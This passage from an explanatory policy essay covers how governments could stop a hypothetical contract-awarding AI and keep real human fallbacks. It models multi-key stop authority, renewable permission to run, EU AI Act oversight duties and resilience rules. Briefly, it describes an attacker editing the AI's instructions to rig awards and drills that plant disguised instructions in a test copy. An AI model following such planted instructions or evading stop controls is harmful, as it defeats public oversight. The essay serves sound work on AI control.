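Perez's survey left out laws, such as procurement law, that govern an activity whether or not people use AI for it. A court might well be able to suspend the bridge contract under such a law, without any special power over the AI. The survey therefore shows that AI law has neglected how to stop AI systems, but governments may still be able to stop them under other laws. In June 2026, for example, the United States used export controls, and Anthropic then withdrew its models from everyone.

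In July 2026 two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to suspend or shut down its AI after certain incidents. It has not become law.

### How many people should it take?

Suppose the hypothetical country gives stop keys to five bodies: the agency that runs the AI, the audit office, a court, a parliamentary committee and the cybersecurity agency. Each has a 5 per cent chance of being under an attacker's control and a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable when someone needs it, and all these chances are independent. If any one body can stop the AI, the chance that an attacker can stop it is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 per cent.

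If three must agree, an attacker has to control at least three. The chance of that is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵

or about 0.12 per cent. But the country will then be unable to make a necessary stop whenever three or more holders are unavailable, which happens about 0.9 per cent of the time.

| Holders who must agree | Chance that an attacker could stop the AI | Chance that too few holders are available for a necessary stop |
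|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Two or three holders looks about right. If attempts at a wrongful stop are as common as real emergencies, three is better than two unless failing to make a necessary stop is more than about 2.6 times as bad as suffering a wrongful one. Failing to stop a tender system may not be that bad, since most awards can wait, but failing to stop an AI that could cut off a city's water could easily be much worse.

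These figures are optimistic. A holder under an attacker's control can also refuse to help with a necessary stop, which raises the chance that a three-key stop fails from 0.9 to 2.4 per cent. The holders may not be independent either. A minister who appoints all five may in effect hold every key. If all five use a login service that is down 1 per cent of the time, those outages alone roughly double the 0.9 per cent chance of failure.

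The country could also require different numbers of keys for different actions. Any one holder might be able to pause new awards for two days, but keeping the AI off for longer would take three keys. A wrongful pause would delay about 133 tenders, which is inconvenient but usually reversible. Changing the AI's instructions should take at least three keys, because an attacker who can edit them can choose the winners. A holder who ordered a pause would have to give reasons publicly, to discourage misuse. Perez similarly recommends that emergency stop orders state their reasons, expire after a short time unless renewed, and specify the conditions for restarting.

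People could also design the AI to stop unless they renew its permission to run. An attacker could not then keep a corrupted AI running just by cutting off the people who wanted to stop it. Perez describes proposals to build this requirement into computer chips. Similarly, a driver on a Victorian railway who heard a small explosive charge go off on the track had to stop, then proceed cautiously and treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger.

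But it would also make accidental stops more likely. If three of the five holders had to renew the AI's permission every week, there would be about a 36 per cent chance each year that too few were available for at least one renewal (1 − 0.9914^52). Monthly renewals would reduce this to about 10 per cent, but a corrupted AI could then run for up to a month before its permission expired.

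## What must a fallback have in order to work?

Once anyone turns the stop keys in the hypothetical country, for any reason, the tenders depend on the fallback. A government can promise a fallback in one sentence of a policy document, and the law seldom requires much more. The strictest rules on keeping a service going apply to banks and insurers.

### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for faults, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override it and stop it safely. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two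 competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law may exempt the police and border control.

All these duties concern people who supervise a working system. Article 14 does not require these people to be able to do the system's job if it stops, and it sets no minimum number of supervisors or time per case.

Even the duties the AI Act does impose are hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there is still no clear standard for when oversight is "effective" or when an overseer understands a system well enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the law focuses on suppliers and so neglects other causes of automation bias, such as the work setting. If tender officials approve everything because they have 100 awards to review each month, the supplier can do little about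 it.

The European Commission's *Article 15* allows suppliers to make a system robust through technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". A spare server would fit that description, even if no person could take over. The article also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's weaknesses, which describes an intruder better than an administrator who uses a valid password to add a line about steel.

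Neither article's duties apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the main list of high-risk uses, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on a further extension, since the new date does not depend on the standards being finished. Public authorities get longer for systems already in service by the new date. A ministry that started using a benefits AI in November 2027 and did not significantly change its design would have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

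The articles may never apply to the tender office. *Annex III*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists systems that decide whether people qualify for essential public benefits as high-risk, so an AI that settles housing benefit would almost certainly count. It does not list awarding contracts, choosing tax returns to audit or issuing building permits, and the 2026 amendment gives tools that score permit applications as an example of "other AI systems".

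Sanchez-Graells criticised this omission in *Where does the proposed EU AI Act place procurement?*, when the act was still a draft. A biased tender system harms the public through the market, for instance by raising prices, and that harm is hard to see in any single tender. Sanchez-Graells also saw little reason to spare public bodies the requirements, since a properly run electronic procurement system should meet most of them anyway. Legislators did not add procurement to the list, and Sanchez-Graells later wrote in *Public Procurement of Artificial Intelligence* that the public sector's acquisition and use of AI was "largely unregulated".

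### Rules for keeping a service going

Financial regulators assume that systems will fail. British banks and insurers must set limits on disruption, called impact tolerances, map everything each important service depends on, and show that they could stay within the limits in a severe but plausible emergency. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to test their systems, report incidents and manage their dependence on technology suppliers. According to Shelby, both sets of rules cover AI.

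Shelby argues that there is a gap between these financial rules and laws like the AI Act. The AI Act addresses whether a system deserves trust, while the financial rules address whether the service can survive without it. A bank could have an accurate, fair and well-supervised AI for approving loans and still be unable to approve any if the supplier withdrew it. Nobody may notice this risk, because different departments usually handle the two sets of rules and rarely share their records.

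In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum telling federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable. Federal information security law separately requires plans to keep agencies' computer systems running. But a plan that only restores these systems doesn't prepare officials to decide cases without them. The memorandum also doesn't bind state agencies such as Michigan's.

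European public bodies are also subject to some continuity rules. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, note that the EU's 2022 directive on critical entities counts public administration among its 11 sectors. But a tender office, unlike a bank, seldom has to name the longest interruption it can tolerate and prove that it could cope.

### When a fallback is fictional

Shelby proposes ranking each use of AI by its criticality, meaning how much harm its failure would do, and its substitutability, meaning how easily the service could go on without it. A use is "substitutable" if another model could take over in reasonable time, "degradable" if people or simple rules could provide a reduced service, and "irreducible" if nothing could replace it. The combinations give four tiers, with the most dangerous at the top. Applied to the hypothetical country, they might look like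 this:

| Use of AI | Harm if it stops | What could replace it | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing benefit, with no human assessors left | High | Nothing | 1 |
| Bridge repairs | High after some weeks | Officials who still judge bids | 2 |
| Forecasts of next year's prices | Low | Nothing | 3 |
| Orders for desks | Low | Another model | 4 |

A single AI could do all four jobs, so the country should rank the services and not the software.

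A use can also move up a tier without any change to the AI. Shelby's example is a company whose AI answers customers' questions while a call centre stands ready to take over. This use is in tier 2, but each cut to the call centre's staff moves it closer to tier 1. As its experienced officials retired, the tender office would move up in the same way.

Shelby's central claim is that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". People count as a fallback only if the organisation employs enough of them, they can still do the work without the AI, and they practise often enough to keep that ability. Otherwise the fallback is "fictional", even if the official risk register lists it. For uses that cannot have a fallback, Shelby recommends planning how to leave the supplier and designing the software so that the model can be replaced.

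Shelby illustrates the proposed ranking with invented examples, and its categories depend on judgment. The claim about fictional fallbacks is more persuasive. The Irish ransomware attack suggests that a fallback can also work without much of a plan, as the hospitals' paper charts did.

As well as practice, a fallback needs somebody assigned to the job. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that organisations have to assign oversight to particular people and train them for it. They describe three increasingly demanding things an overseer might do: take over when the AI fails, catch its errors, or work with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. An official who is good at one may be bad at another, so an agency should decide which it wants before choosing and training its staff.

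### Six measures and the evidence for them

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| A delay before signing contracts | A corrupted award takes effect before anyone can object | Long use in procurement, though not designed for corrupted AI |
| Offline records | Officials cannot see which cases are open | Real outages, including the Korean fire |
| A reduced service planned in advance | Urgent cases wait behind trivial ones | Real outages in which some work could wait |
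| Regular manual work | Officials lose the skill | Indirect and mixed, from pilots and doctors |
| Staff who do not need the AI's tools | One fault stops both the AI and its replacements | Real outages, and one comparison of people with and without AI help |
| Exercises for outages and corruption | Gaps in the plan stay hidden until an emergency | A small experiment on training, otherwise proposals |

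**Delay** is the easiest to introduce, because European procurement law already requires it for many large contracts. The authority tells the bidders who won, then waits at least ten days before signing so that losers can challenge the result. If the hypothetical country did this for all its tenders, about 670 awards would be waiting for a signature at any time. Officials who discovered tampering could cancel those without breaking a contract. Each contract would be signed ten days later, but the office would still process 2,000 a month. Delay helps little if nobody uses the time to check the awards, and it doesn't suit emergency repairs.

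Sharma and Pursiainen recommend that AI running power grids and other critical infrastructure be unable to take a high-consequence action until a person approves it. They would let AI act alone on routine work and on tasks where people are too slow, such as balancing electricity supply within milliseconds. Few government decisions are that urgent, so a government office that awards contracts has less excuse for skipping human approval of its largest ones.

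**Offline records** are easy to keep, but someone has to test whether they open when the network is down. A nightly list of open cases is useless if the only program that can read it runs on the network that has failed.

**A reduced service** needs legal preparation. During an outage, the country might award contracts for simple purchases to the lowest qualified bidder. It cannot fairly change the criteria after companies have bid, so the tender documents must state from the start which rule will apply if the AI is unavailable. For housing benefit, the government could pay existing claimants the same amount as last month and correct mistakes later, but it would have to promise not to treat the resulting overpayments as fraud, given what happened in Michigan. New applicants would still need a human assessor.

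The need for **regular manual work** follows from the research on lost skills, but those studies mostly measured the effects of relying on automation. They did not compare practice schedules, so we can't infer from them whether an official needs to judge two bids a month or ten.

A fallback needs **staff who do not need the AI's tools**, and they are harder to find than one might expect. An official who takes over from the tender AI may ask a chatbot to summarise a 900-page bid, and the chatbot may run on the same supplier's model. In an outage, the chatbot would be unavailable too. After a corruption, it might repeat the original error, and Shi and colleagues' comparison suggests that people who have seen an AI's answer may be worse at correcting it. The office can guard against this inexpensively by keeping a plain search program on separate computers and limiting the length of bids.

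**Exercises** should simulate a corrupted AI as well as an outage, because an outage drill tests only half the plan. In an outage drill, the office switches off the AI for a day, counts how many cases officials settle, and checks whether they can log in, find the files and legally sign an award. A day is too short to show how they would cope with a growing backlog, so one drill a year might last a week.

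In a corruption drill, someone from a body outside the agency adds a disguised instruction to a copy of the AI and runs invented bids through it alongside real ones. The organisers record how long officials take to notice, whether they know who can order a pause, and whether they choose a clean backup. No real contract should depend on the altered copy. The outside body also needs a sealed record of each drill, made before the drill starts. Otherwise, an administrator caught tampering with the AI could claim it was only a test.

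Some evidence suggests that practising with a faulty machine helps. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail occasionally during training checked its advice more thoroughly, although this did not remove the risk entirely. The experiment was small and involved accidental faults, whereas an attacker would try to make a false award look right. Sharma and Pursiainen also call for simulation training and exercises, partly because stress and too much information impair people's judgment in a crisis, but they do not test these methods.

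### A one-page plan for the tender office

The 20 remaining officials have about 400 working days a month between them. At the old pace, an ordinary tender takes one day to evaluate, and a very large one is assumed to take five. The office could spend the time like this:

| Task | Days a month | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the 40 largest tenders before seeing the AI's scores | 200 | Catch errors where they cost most |
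| Evaluate 100 other tenders, drawn at random by an outside body, in the same way | 100 | Keep in practice and look for tampering |
| Take part in drills | 20 | Find gaps in the plan |
| Review changes to instructions, and investigate complaints and disagreements | 80 | Stop bad changes and follow up warnings |

The rest of the page would hold the standing rules:

- Every ordinary award waits ten days before anyone signs the contract.
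- A list of open cases goes to a separate computer each night.
- The law names the officials who may award contracts while the AI is off.
- During an outage, simple purchases go to the lowest qualified bidder, urgent needs get short contracts, and everything else waits.
- A named outside body decides when the AI may restart.

The plan uses the same evaluations for practice and for checking. Under the earlier assumptions about full evaluations, officials would stop a rigged bridge contract 56 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.7), compared with 21 per cent if they only looked quickly at every award.

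But under this plan, nobody reads the other 1,860 awards. If an attacker altered 20 of the smaller awards each month, quick looks would stop about four of them, while this plan would usually stop one or none. The plan would have about a 57 per cent chance of exposing at least one in the first month, and 92 per cent within three months. An office that mainly feared small frauds might prefer quick looks, but they would not keep its officials in practice at judging a whole bid.

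The gain in an outage could be large. In 18 days, 20 officials have 240 working days, and without a plan they would settle 240 of the 1,200 tenders. Suppose half the tenders are simple purchases, and an official can settle ten a day on price alone. Those 600 would take 60 days of work, leaving 180 days for 180 urgent tenders of ordinary size. The office would settle 780, or 65 per cent, and the very large contracts would wait. (If a clerk really can settle ten a day, the country might ask why it needs an AI for those purchases in the first place.)

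### Does a real fallback cost as much as the old workforce?

Replacing the AI completely would take a hundred trained officials working at the old pace. A government that kept them all would save nothing on salaries and would also be paying for the AI. A smaller staff working at that pace could not do all of the AI's work, but it might still be a useful fallback.

A complete fallback for tenders would take more work than an order for desks usually justifies. Suppose the AI fails for 18 days once a year and 960 tenders would otherwise wait. Keeping 80 more officials all year would take 19,200 days of work, or 20 days for each tender they handled during the failure, compared with one day in the old office.

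But the country only needs people to take over the work that cannot wait. If that is a fifth of the tenders, 20 practised officials are enough. The urgent share therefore matters more than the total, and it differs greatly between services. Nearly every housing benefit payment is urgent, so the benefit office may need many more people in reserve, even with an emergency rule for existing claimants.

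A part-time reserve could reduce the cost. The tender office could recruit 40 former officials who now work elsewhere in government and have each evaluate bids for two days a month. That would take 80 working days a month, the equivalent of four full-time salaries. In an 18-day outage, they could settle another 240 tenders even at half the old pace, raising the total from 780 to 1,020.

The reserve would have to come from offices that could spare it. If the tax agency used the same supplier's model, the outage would leave it short of staff too, and it would want its own people back. Former tender officials also retire, so after some years the office would have to train replacements who had never done the job full time.

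A reserve is also an easy target for budget cuts, since it appears to do nothing in a good year. Counting its cost before buying the AI would help protect it, as would a legal minimum for staff and practice. With that cost included, some AI systems would no longer save money. The country might still want one because it is faster or harder to bribe, but it should not count reserve salaries it must keep paying as savings. If it decides not to pay for a reserve, it should publish how long each kind of decision would wait in an outage, so builders and families can prepare.
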